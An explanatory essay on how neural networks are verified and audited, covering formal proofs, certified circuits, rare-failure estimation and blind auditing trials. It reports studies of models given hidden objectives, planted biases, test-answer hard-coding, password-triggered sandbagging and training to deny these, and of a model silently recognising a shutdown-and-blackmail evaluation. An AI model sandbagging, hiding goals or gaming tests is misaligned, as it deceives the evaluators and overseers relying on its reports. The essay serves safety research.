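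Researchers have since obtained useful bounds for networks that do modular addition and related algebraic operations. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle to doing the same for larger models is that people have had to write the proofs by hand. The paper proposes building the proofs from a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but has features that span several layers. It does not yet include such a formal proof. Nobody has published a compact proof for anything like a coding assistant or a pedestrian detector.

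### Verification without a mechanism

Computer scientists have been proving properties of neural networks for years without reverse engineering them. They give a verification program the network and descriptions of the allowed inputs and the unsafe outputs. The program tries to find an allowed input that produces an unsafe output, or to prove that none exists.

A network with two neurons shows how this works. Let the input *x* lie between −1 and 1, and let the output be

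max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*).

Suppose that any output above 1.5 is unsafe. Each term can be as large as 1, so adding the two maximums gives an upper limit of 2, which is too high to prove that the network is safe. The program then splits the range at zero. The first term is 0 when *x* is negative, and the second is 0 when *x* is positive, so the output is at most 1 in both cases. The network is therefore safe on the whole range, including the infinitely many values that nobody tested.

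Each neuron that can be either on or off may double the number of cases, so 30 such neurons can produce a billion. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance quickly. The software therefore uses approximate limits and splits cases only when those limits aren't enough. If it runs out of time, it stops without an answer.

This method does not require anyone to know what a neuron represents. Its usual guarantee, called local robustness, is narrow. For example, it might show that a network gives the same answer for a particular photograph of a pedestrian as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount. If the pedestrian takes one step to the left, many pixels change by more than that, and the guarantee no longer applies. Gross and colleagues contrast this with their own proofs, which concern accuracy over the whole range of inputs. Knowing the mechanism let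 them cover that range without checking every case.

### Circuits with guarantees

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) applied verification to circuits themselves. They wanted to guarantee that a circuit matches its network on every input in a region, not only on the images an analyst happened to check. As in Ladner and Althoff's bounds on replacement models, the two outputs match if they differ by no more than a tolerance *δ*. The researchers set everything outside the circuit to zero. To prove the match, they joined the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then used a verification program to check whether the two outputs could differ by more than *δ* on any input in the region.

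The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and goes through the components one at a time, removing each one if the program can prove that the guarantee holds without it. For comparison, the researchers ran the same search with an ordinary check on sample images instead of a proof. They searched four small vision networks for a circuit for each group of three images. A component was a neuron in the digit network and a filter (a small grid of weights applied across the image) in the others.

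| What the network sees | Components | Circuits from samples: average size | Share that matched across the region | Certified circuits: average size | Average search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Animals and vehicles | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Runways | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

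The certified circuits matched in every case and were only slightly larger. The ordinary search took less than half a second, but over half of its circuits failed somewhere close to the images used to find them. This is strong evidence that agreement on a few images does not reliably predict agreement nearby.

The regions were small. For the digit network, each pixel's value could change by up to 0.01. When the researchers allowed changes of up to 0.05, none of the circuits found from samples matched the network across the region, and the certified circuits grew to an average of 29 of the 31 neurons. Circuits that large explain very little because they include almost the whole network.

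The guarantee is also limited in the three classification networks, where it covers only the score for the correct class, with a tolerance of 2 or 5 logits. The scores for other classes could differ by any amount, so a circuit could meet the guarantee and still choose a different class from the network.

The second guarantee addresses the objection that a circuit's score depends on what the analyst puts in place of the ablated components. It requires the circuit to match the network when those components are set to any values they could take on images in the region. For the animal and vehicle network, the search took about 90 minutes and kept 66 of the 72 filters. Circuits found by setting components to zero were almost as large, but only 46% of them met the guarantee.

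The third guarantee concerns minimality, which is hard to define because a circuit can contain unnecessary components even when no single one can be removed without changing the output. Suppose a network computes *a* − *b* + *c*, where *a* and *b* are both max(0, *x*) and *c* is *x*. Removing any one of the three changes the output for positive *x*, but removing both *a* and *b* leaves it unchanged because they cancel. Hadad and colleagues prove that their search avoids this problem if adding components to a faithful circuit can never make it unfaithful, and they identify guarantees that have this property. A slower algorithm puts a lower limit on the size of any adequate circuit. In some runs on the digit network, the circuit they had found was exactly that size, so no smaller one existed, though there could still be a different circuit of the same size.

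Gross and colleagues used an understanding of the mechanism to prove something about a network, but Hadad and colleagues proved something about the circuits themselves. Their circuits are lists of neurons or filters, and nobody had to work out what any neuron or filter does. The verification program has to process the network and the circuit together, so a certifier who only wants a guarantee about the network's output could more easily verify the network directly. The certified circuit is useful to someone who already plans to rely on it, for example to explain a decision or to choose which components to remove.

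Size is the main limit on both kinds of verification. The digit network has 10,479 weights and the runway network has only eight filters, yet some checks exceeded their 45-second time limit. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current tools cannot handle the most advanced models, but they expect the tools to improve.

### Estimating rare failures from internals

A certifier may not need a proof. A trustworthy estimate that a model fails once in a billion requests would be useful, but ordinary sampling needs billions of tests to produce one. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, asked whether using a model's internals could produce such an estimate with far fewer tests.

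The experiments used transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random text, such as strings of Python tokens. A model "failed" when its top prediction was a particular token. The tokens were chosen so that this happened on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs, and the true rates were established by running each model on 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

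Importance sampling estimates the rate of rare failures by making them more common in testing and then correcting for the increase. Suppose a coding assistant fails whenever a request contains a phrase that appears in one request in a million. A tester writes requests in which the phrase appears half the time. Each failure is now 500,000 times as common as in real use, so the tester counts it as 1/500,000 of a failure. Half the test requests fail, which gives the correct estimate of one in a million. Wu and Hilton used gradients from inside the model to find the tokens that made the target output more likely.

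This works only if the search finds some failures. The alternative, activation extrapolation, works without any. Wu and Hilton's main version splits each list of activations into two parts and recombines the parts from different inputs. For example, a failure might require both parts to be unusually high, with each part high on one input in 10,000. Among 65,536 inputs, about seven would have a high first part and about seven a high second part, but probably none would have both. Pairing every first part with every second part gives 4.3 billion combinations, of which about 43 would have both. The estimate is therefore one in 100 million, which is correct only if the two parts are independent.

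Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by recombination. Both clearly beat ordinary sampling, while a simpler form of extrapolation barely did. Wu and Hilton still see a case for extrapolation because some failures are practically impossible to find by searching. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which turns an input into a scrambled code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen code, but the probability of getting that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

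Later work makes the ranking less clear. The formula that Wu and Hilton used to score the estimates cannot handle an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's results using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without this adjustment. For the rarest events, importance sampling often found no failures and returned zero, from which a certifier would learn no more than from a test run with no failures. Recombination avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probabilities, especially for the rarest events.

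Parulekar and Liu also tried a method that approaches the failure in stages. A one-in-a-billion event can be broken into nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance, which is common enough to sample. They took these steps through the model's activations instead of through text. Their estimates were less biased than those from recombination but varied more from token to token. Some were far too low because the activations did not always fit the distribution the method assumes.

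Which method is better depends on which errors matter more. If *p* is the true probability and *q* the estimate, Wu and Hilton's formula gives a penalty of

*p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets 1.4. By this measure, recombination beat the new method. When Parulekar and Liu penalised both kinds of error about equally, the new method won on two of the three models and tied on the third. A certifier would usually prefer an estimate that is too high to one that is too low, but an estimate a thousand times too high could keep a safe system out of use.

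None of these methods requires a circuit that a person can read. Wu and Hilton did their work at the Alignment Research Center, which also funded the research on compact proofs. The center's researchers conjecture that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that uses the network's structure can estimate it at least as well. The talk *Low probability estimation* calls this the matching sampling principle. In the center's *Competing with sampling*, the explanation of a network is a formal object that may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. A program would read it and calculate the estimate. Certifiers would get a number, but no account of the mechanism that they could check themselves.

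The clearest success so far is on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a method that is substantially more efficient than sampling on wide MLPs with random weights. Without running any samples, it tracks statistical summaries of the activations from layer to layer. Parulekar and Liu point out that the guarantees and experiments apply to these mathematically convenient networks, not to trained language models. A certifier has to worry about structure created by training, such as a planted trigger, and a random network has no such structure. The Alignment Research Center has since launched a public contest to improve the estimates, also for random MLPs.

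### The specification problem

All these methods require someone to define mathematically the property to prove or the failure to count. Gross and colleagues acknowledge this limit, saying that their approach covers any aspect of performance that has a formal specification. Such a specification is easy to write for the task of finding the largest of four numbers.

No formula defines what counts as a pedestrian in an image, so verification of a pedestrian detector usually proves local robustness, which means that small changes to a given image do not change the detector's output. This does not prove that the output is correct. A detector that misses a pedestrian in the original image and in every altered version can still pass, just as it can pass a test that checks for consistent outputs across transformed photographs.

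The same problem is harder for language models. Wu and Hilton suggest that "the model writes buggy code" could be made formal by asking GPT-4 whether the code contains bugs and counting each "yes". This is precise enough for an estimate, but the estimate would measure how often GPT-4 reports a bug, and a coding assistant could score perfectly while inserting vulnerabilities that GPT-4 overlooks. The certifier also has to specify the inputs formally. Wu and Hilton propose a distribution broad enough to include any input the model might receive in use, but some of those inputs would be very strange, so the definition of catastrophe would have to be so demanding that no model could meet it by accident.

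"The model is not deceptive" has no agreed formal statement. Suppose a model reports finding no vulnerabilities in code that contains one. The report is a mistake if the model missed the vulnerability, but a deception if the model detected it and concealed it. The words are the same in both cases, so the output alone can't distinguish them.

A definition of deception could refer to the model's internals, for instance by counting a denial as deceptive if a probe reads "vulnerability present" from the activations. A proof would then cover only what that probe detects, and it would miss an assistant that misleads people with selected true statements. The Alignment Research Center's plan for preventing catastrophes also requires a precise definition. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists among the plan's ingredients a mathematically well-defined function that scores a model's outputs, or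 perhaps states of the world, even if the function is too slow to use.

Narrower properties are easier to state. For the assistant with the planted fault, a certifier could ask for a proof that changing the year in a request never changes whether a particular scanner flags the resulting code. Such a proof would rule out the planted fault as far as the scanner can detect it. But someone would first have to suspect that the year is the trigger, and the proof would not cover one based on the customer's name.

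## Which tools find hidden faults in trials?

A certifier can ask for proof that a fault is absent only if someone has thought of that fault. Researchers run auditing trials to measure how well people and programs search for unknown faults. One team plants a behaviour in a model. A second team, which does not know what the behaviour is, investigates the model with assigned tools and reports what it found. The first team then scores the report against what it planted, as Casper and colleagues did with the triggers they planted in image classifiers.

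Marks and colleagues (2025) ran a trial that later ones have built on. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from the programs that rate a model's answers during training, and to conceal that objective. Four teams with different levels of access investigated the model, and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). One technique that led teams to it was inspecting the active features of a sparse autoencoder (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026, *The Model Organism Lottery*).

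The result is encouraging for white-box tools, but four teams and one model are too few to show which tools were responsible for it. A more experienced team or a lucky early clue could produce the same outcome. People also can't repeat the audit with another tool once they know the answer.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead of human teams because an agent can repeat the same audit many times without remembering the answer. They started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model made by Meta, and gave each copy one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and "solving" impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests.

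The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the behaviour had appeared. Many of these models confessed when asked directly, so the researchers trained them to stop. The milder version of this training had the model imitate answers that kept the behaviour secret, and the stronger version also penalised confessions. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of training against confession produced 56 models.

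The investigating agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the target model in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. The agent audited each target model 16 times in each configuration, so each overall success rate comes from 896 audits.

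Three of the black-box tools change how the agent gets text from the target. With prefilling, the agent writes the opening words of the target's answer. With user sampling, the target writes the user's next message instead of its own. With text completion, the target continues plain text outside any conversation. Each of these tools comes in a plain version and a "scaffolded" version, in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and runs the target on all of them. Another tool supplies summaries of test conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing program.

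| Tool available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only (the default) | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, plain | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| User sampling, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The best tool, scaffolded text completion, succeeded in 58.0% of audits overall, but its results varied widely with how the models were trained. For document-trained models, it succeeded in 86.6% of audits with the milder training against confession and 82.6% with the stronger. It must therefore have succeeded in only about 31% of audits of conversation-trained models. This is probably because a model trained on documents tends to reproduce similar ones when it continues plain text. If so, the tool is recovering the training material, and a natural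 fault might not have such material to recover.

The five white-box tools were two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and activation oracles. The logit lens converts activations from a middle layer into scores for the next token, as if the model had stopped there. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On document-trained models with the milder training, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On conversation-trained models with the same training, the average stayed within a percentage point of the default. On models with the stronger training, it was 3.5 to 3.8 points below the default.

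Activation oracles and one form of steering were the most useful of the five white-box tools in AuditBench, while sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any type of model. The results favour black-box tools over these white-box tools, which are coarser than circuit analysis. None of the 13 configurations included circuit tracing, so the results don't show how well it finds hidden faults.

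### Why useful evidence may not help the auditor

A tool can produce good evidence without improving the audit. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the agent never used the tool, as happened in two thirds of the audits where plain text completion was available. Scaffolded text completion reliably exposed certain behaviours in document-trained models, but with the plain version the agent found those behaviours in only about 15% of audits.

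Tools can also distract the agent. Steering towards honesty often made models confess to misconduct they had not committed, and the agent then followed false leads. When the agent read the Petri summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as it did with chat alone. In half of those audits, it used its questions to check ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, a topic it almost never raised with chat alone. It also missed some behaviours it would normally have found.

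Another cause is that recognising evidence for a known fault is much easier than inferring an unknown fault from evidence. In the model that hard-codes test answers, the sparse autoencoder showed active features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Someone who knew about the fault would see the connection at once, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed it. So a demonstration in which researchers find a fault they already know about is weak evidence of how a tool would perform in a blind search.

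A sparse autoencoder did help in one case. With chat alone, the agent detected a document-trained model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 audits. With the autoencoder, it succeeded in 8 of 16, after features about regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 with scaffolded prefilling, and in as many with scaffolded text completion. This model was also one of the 12 on which the researchers had tuned their tools, so these results may somewhat overstate how well all the tools work.

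Some of the gap may come from the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, which is a small model. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may depend less on scaffolding. They also had to filter the output of sparse autoencoders and activation oracles in several stages before the agent could use it.

### Pando

A white-box tool can also look more useful than it is. An auditor might use a sparse autoencoder to discover a rule that the model would have explained if asked, in which case the audit succeeds but didn't need the autoencoder. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which the researchers control for this by deciding what each model will disclose about itself.

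Researchers trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. Each question describes a case in ten fields. In one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy, and the fields include the level of oversight, whether logging is on and the estimated risk. The rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. A rule that uses three fields might be to answer yes only if oversight is low, logging is off and the risk is above 70.

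A third of the models learned to explain their answers honestly, and a third learned no explanations. The remaining third learned to give false explanations that name only irrelevant fields.

In each audit, GPT-5.1 received ten questions with the model's answers, usually along with the output of one tool, and wrote the rule it inferred. GPT-4.1 then used that rule to predict the model's answers to 90 other questions. The scores below show how often those predictions were correct.

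| Information besides the ten answers | No explanation | Honest explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

The gradients show how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if a field changed slightly. Researchers devised relevance patching, a related method, to find circuits, but here it only scores each field's importance. These two methods gained roughly 3 to 5 points over the ten answers alone when explanations were absent or false, but asking the model worked best when explanations were honest.

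Circuit tracing, which used attribution graphs built from publicly available transcoders, gave no reliable benefit. It scored lower than the ten answers alone in two of the three groups, though each score is uncertain by about two points either way.

Zhong and colleagues also wrote a program that did almost as well as relevance patching without using the network's internals. It searched for decision trees consistent with the ten answers and combined their votes. It scored 77.1% when there were no explanations and 78.5% when the explanations were false. However, the program relied on the rule being a decision tree, which a real auditor would not know. With four-field rules, every method was right only about 57% to 61% of the time.

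To see why most tools failed, the researchers analysed the scores that each tool gave to the fields in 80 of the models. Whether a field belonged to the hidden rule accounted for 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, beyond what the field's name and value explained, compared with 19% for plain gradients and 2% for the logit lens. Nearly half of the variation in the logit lens's scores depended only on which field was being scored. A high logit lens score for a car's colour, for example, therefore mostly indicates that the model has represented the colour, not that the colour affects the decision.

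### A limit on what internals can add

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any such tool can help. Let *A* be the best accuracy anyone could achieve using the transcript (the questions asked and the answers received) and the model's own explanation. Let *A*⁺ be the best accuracy when the tool's output is available as well. Then

0 ≤ *A*⁺ − *A* ≤ √(½ *I*),

where *I* is the information that the tool's output adds about the model's answer to a new question, beyond the transcript and the explanation. The technical name for *I* is conditional mutual information, measured here with natural logarithms.

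Suppose the transcript and explanation leave an auditor with even odds on whether the next answer is "yes". The tool's output then raises the probability of "yes" to 55% in half of cases and lowers it to 45% in the other half. The auditor can now be right 55% of the time, a gain of 5 percentage points. The output adds 0.005 units of information, compared with 0.69 for revealing the answer. The formula limits the gain to √(½ × 0.005) = 5%, so the auditor has gained the maximum.

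The limit holds because accuracy cannot rise by more than the average shift in probability, and a large average shift requires a lot of information. If the model's explanation is honest and complete, *I* is zero and no tool can add anything. A large *I* does not guarantee a gain, because the formula describes the best possible use of the tool's output. In practice, a tool can distract an auditor enough that they do worse with it than without it.

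Pando is a narrow test of circuit analysis. GPT-5.1 received the traced circuits as text and could not choose new questions or intervene in the model, although analysts rely on interventions to confirm hypotheses drawn from an attribution graph. Zhong and colleagues say that better ways of presenting circuit tracing might improve its results. But the task was unusually favourable in other respects, because the relevant properties were labelled fields in the input and the rules were short.

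### Telling faulty models from sound ones

Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, and the agent always has to make ten guesses, so its success rate doesn't measure false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial led by the UK AI Security Institute that included models with no hidden fault. Sandbagging means hiding a capability during a test, which could lead evaluators to underestimate how dangerous a model is.

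A red team of three or four people prepared five models for the main trial. Two of them sandbagged:

- Cedar, built from a model with 70 billion parameters, imitated one with 8 billion unless the prompt contained a password.
- Oak underperformed only on computer-security puzzles, and only when the list of available software tools had its usual indentation.

The other three models were sound. The red team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages in the middle of their reasoning, to make them look suspicious.

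A blue team of similar size had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes for deception. It classified one of the five models correctly. It accused all three sound models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was sandbagging. The probes would have led to somewhat better verdicts, since they indicated deception in one of the sandbagging models across many tasks. But they also gave false alarms on the odd habits, and the team did not trust them enough to rely on them.

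In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance, and the team caught Cedar this way. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because it ran out of time to try the method on Oak's security puzzles. The training sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging.

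One team and five models are too few to estimate how often any method works. However, the training result suggests that developers could remove this kind of sandbagging without having to detect it, by giving every model this brief training before measuring its capabilities.

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) tried simpler models and had much better results. They trained eight models to predict death or dependency after six months, using data from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients. They also made 24 flawed copies. Some underestimated the risk for a group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had a sudden step in risk at an arbitrary point. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, audited each model three times by sending it data on invented patients and analysing the predictions.

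The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. All three failures were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. Conditions were favourable, because the models had only 25 inputs, the flaws were large and the prompt listed the three kinds of flaw to look for. A script written by people who knew the three kinds found all 24 flaws.

False alarms were common here as well. The auditor reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of unaltered models. Some of these reports were correct, since models trained on real data have peculiarities. But in 11 of the audits, a program that checked the first problem on the list did not find it in the model. Some of these problems may still exist for the kind of patient that the auditor had invented. Liu and Yang recommend having a program check each reported problem against the model before a person reads it.

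Another test, on two of the neural networks, examined whether access to the weights helped the auditor. The auditor had to write a formula that reproduced each network's predictions. Its formulas accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the predictions with the weights, and 94.7% with queries alone, so the weights added little to its descriptions of the networks. Both networks were unaltered, so the test didn't show whether the weights would have helped the auditor find a flaw.

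### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose that a certifier believes there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden fault, and that an audit finds nothing. How much should this reduce the certifier's concern? The answer depends on the audit's power, which is the probability that it finds a fault if there is one. If *p* is the prior probability of a fault, *s* is the power and the auditor never raises a false alarm, then the probability of a fault after a clean audit is

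*p*(1 − *s*) / (*p*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *p*).

If 100 of 1,000 models are faulty, an audit with the 35.5% power of AuditBench's default agent would catch 35.5 of them on average and miss 64.5. All 900 sound models would pass, so 64.5 of the 964.5 models that passed, or 6.7%, would be faulty. With the 58% power of the best tool, 42 of the 942 models that passed, or 4.5%, would be faulty. Even a clean result from the best tool therefore only cuts the chance of a fault by about half, from the original 10%. Getting that chance down to 1% would take a power of about 91%.

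A tool's power also depends on how the fault arose. Scaffolded text completion had a power of about 85% on AuditBench's document-trained models, so a clean audit would leave a 1.7% chance of a fault. Its power fell to about 31% on conversation-trained models, where the remaining chance would be 7.1%. A certifier does not know which kind of trained-in fault, if either, a natural fault would resemble. Lamerton and Roger (2026) report in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that a narrowly triggered loyalty went unnoticed when auditors did not know whom it favoured.

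Assuming no false alarms is generous, given the sandbagging and clinical trials. If an auditor with 58% power also flagged half of all sound models, only 450 of the 900 would pass. The chance of a fault after a clean audit would then be 42/492, or 8.5%. A flag would also be weak evidence of a fault, because only 58 of the 508 flagged models (11.4%) would be faulty.

Repeating the audit helps only if it can find faults it missed before. Two independent audits that each detect 58% of faults would together miss 17.6%, and if neither found a fault, the chance that the model has one would fall to 1.9%. But repeated audits tend to miss the same faults. In Liu and Yang's tests, either all three audits of a flawed model found the flaw or none did. If a tool always detects the same 58% of faults and never detects the rest, repeating a clean audit adds no evidence that the model is safe.

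Adding a different tool can be more useful than repeating an audit with the same one. In AuditBench, the agent with chat alone found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but a tendency to agree with mistaken users in only 17. With the Petri summaries, it found the concern for animal welfare in only 37 audits, but the tendency to agree in 41. Petri had a lower success rate overall, but someone who had already run the chat-only audit would learn more by adding Petri than by repeating that audit.

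### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

All these figures come from trials in which researchers planted the faults. If planted faults are easier or harder to find than natural ones, the measured power will be wrong for real audits. The trials could also favour the wrong tools, because a planting method may leave traces that only some tools detect.

Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the method of planting a quirk affects how easily tools reveal it. They gave small language models one of three harmless quirks, which were believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They planted each quirk by several methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Any large difference in how easily a tool revealed the quirk would then come mainly from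 how it was planted.

Activation oracles revealed the quirk in 41.1% of attempts on average, but the rate varied widely with how the quirk had been planted. It was only 10.8% when the researchers had mixed the quirk into the training data that the original developer used to refine the model, which is probably closer to how a natural fault would arise. It was 16.3% for models that had learned the quirk by imitating the answers of another model that had it. The ranking of the planting methods changed from one quirk to another, so no simple correction can convert results on one type of planted fault into results on another.

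The tools also worked better when the researchers could compare the altered model with the version from before the quirk was added. An auditor of a new commercial model often has no earlier version to compare. Szablewski and colleagues used models with about a billion parameters and trivial quirks, so the percentages may not apply to larger models with dangerous faults.

A planted fault can also be harder to find than a natural one. Taylor and colleagues point out that their red team trained the models directly to underperform. A model that decided to sandbag might reveal this in its written reasoning, but Cedar and Oak didn't have to reason about whether to underperform. AuditBench's training against confession may also make faults harder to find, since a model with a natural fault won't necessarily have been trained to deny it.

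Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for odd behaviour in models' answers to real user requests instead of planting faults. They then edited the requests to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function that generates random numbers in 26 of 30 answers. The function's two parameters were named "max" and "min", which did not match how the code used them. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers.

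These experiments supplied questions with known answers. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and predicted whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. In some runs, it could consult a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in ordinary sentences. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two main models tested. The result was the same when other companies' models made the predictions, and after an overnight automated search for better prompts and settings.

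Karvonen and colleagues suggest why similar tools succeeded in earlier trials. A planted quirk often appears in the activations as a concept that doesn't belong in the conversation, such as a secret word that nobody has mentioned, so an auditor can look for concepts that are out of place. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the request itself. The tools' output included both the cause (the parameter names, say) and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output included an explicit causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

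Defenders of these tools often reply that the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses for other methods to test. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. In one, a model gave the correct answer to a calculation instead of the wrong result its calculator returned, because it had already worked out the answer while reading the problem. They report that Claude Opus could guess the cause in all four cases from a description of the behaviour alone.

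Karvonen and colleagues let the predictor read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. This ruled out patching and steering. Anthropic's researchers had used steering to investigate whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved better because it recognised tests. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that activations alone may not contain enough information about causes, and that an auditor may need access to the weights or to a circuit. They did not test whether such access would improve the predictions.

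## Is complete reverse engineering a realistic aim?

The tools in these trials reveal only parts of a network. Complete reverse engineering would recover the network's whole algorithm, so an auditor could look up the cause of a behaviour instead of guessing it. Researchers disagree about whether this is possible, whether it could happen soon enough to matter, and whether it is needed to show that a network is safe.

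### The argument for a brain scan

*The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, gives the best-known argument for looking inside models. One of his main worries is that models might learn to deceive people. A deceptive model would give reassuring answers, so its behaviour is poor evidence about whether it is deceptive. He compares questioning such a model to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. The answers may be of some use, but nobody should rely on them.

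Amodei wants a scan that has a high probability of detecting many kinds of problem in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would use it as doctors use MRI, scanning a model, treating the problem and scanning again. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei said he would bet strongly on a reliable scan within five to ten years, but he feared that extremely capable AI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

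Detecting most problems is a smaller aim than understanding a whole network. Anthropic's researchers had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures, they had found about 3% at most. A doctor can detect a tumour without knowing what every cell does, and researchers might similarly be able to detect most problems without finding every feature, but they would need to find the features involved in deceit.

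Later evidence supports Amodei's premise that a model's words can leave out something important. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 with a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in ordinary sentences. In one scenario, the model learned that an engineer who was having an affair planned to shut it down. It refused to blackmail him and never mentioned that the situation might be a test, but the descriptions of its activations included "safety evaluation context". In 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions indicated more than 5% of the time that the model recognised a test, but in most of them the model almost never mentioned one.

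These descriptions may not be accurate. Anthropic trained the tool to write descriptions from which a second network could reconstruct the activations, and a description can allow this without being true. The tool also doesn't trace circuits, so its success would support reading activations, not complete reverse engineering.

Anthropic's public safety goals in force in October 2026 do not include the 2027 goal. Its *Previous goals* (2026) describes a more modest plan from February 2026 to use interpretability in the company's alignment assessments to produce "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". Anthropic had moderate confidence of achieving this, and high confidence in the parts of the plan that did not involve interpretability. It retired the whole goal on 19 October while it reconsidered which alignment goals are most effective.

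Anthropic (2026) reports in its current Frontier Safety Roadmap that all its recent system cards include evidence from interpretability. That doesn't show what share of problems interpretability methods would detect. In AuditBench, the most successful tool, which was a black-box tool, found 58% of the planted behaviours.

### Must an explanation be as large as the model?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue against the whole project in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They describe large networks as complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact through weak connections. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend that AI researchers also start from higher-level patterns. They prefer representation engineering, which finds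 patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or weakens them, as steering does.

The comparison with weather shows that higher-level study can work, but it doesn't show that small parts never matter. Individual molecules have little effect on a forecast because their movements average out. In other complex systems a tiny part can be decisive, as when a change to a single letter of DNA causes sickle-cell disease. A planted trigger in a coding assistant could also be a small part with a large effect.

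Hendrycks and Hiscott's most specific argument is that an explanation short enough for a person to work with can't capture everything an advanced model does. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation might be a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is at least a billion times smaller. If so short a description were complete, a far simpler model could presumably replace the original. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago. A short explanation must therefore leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

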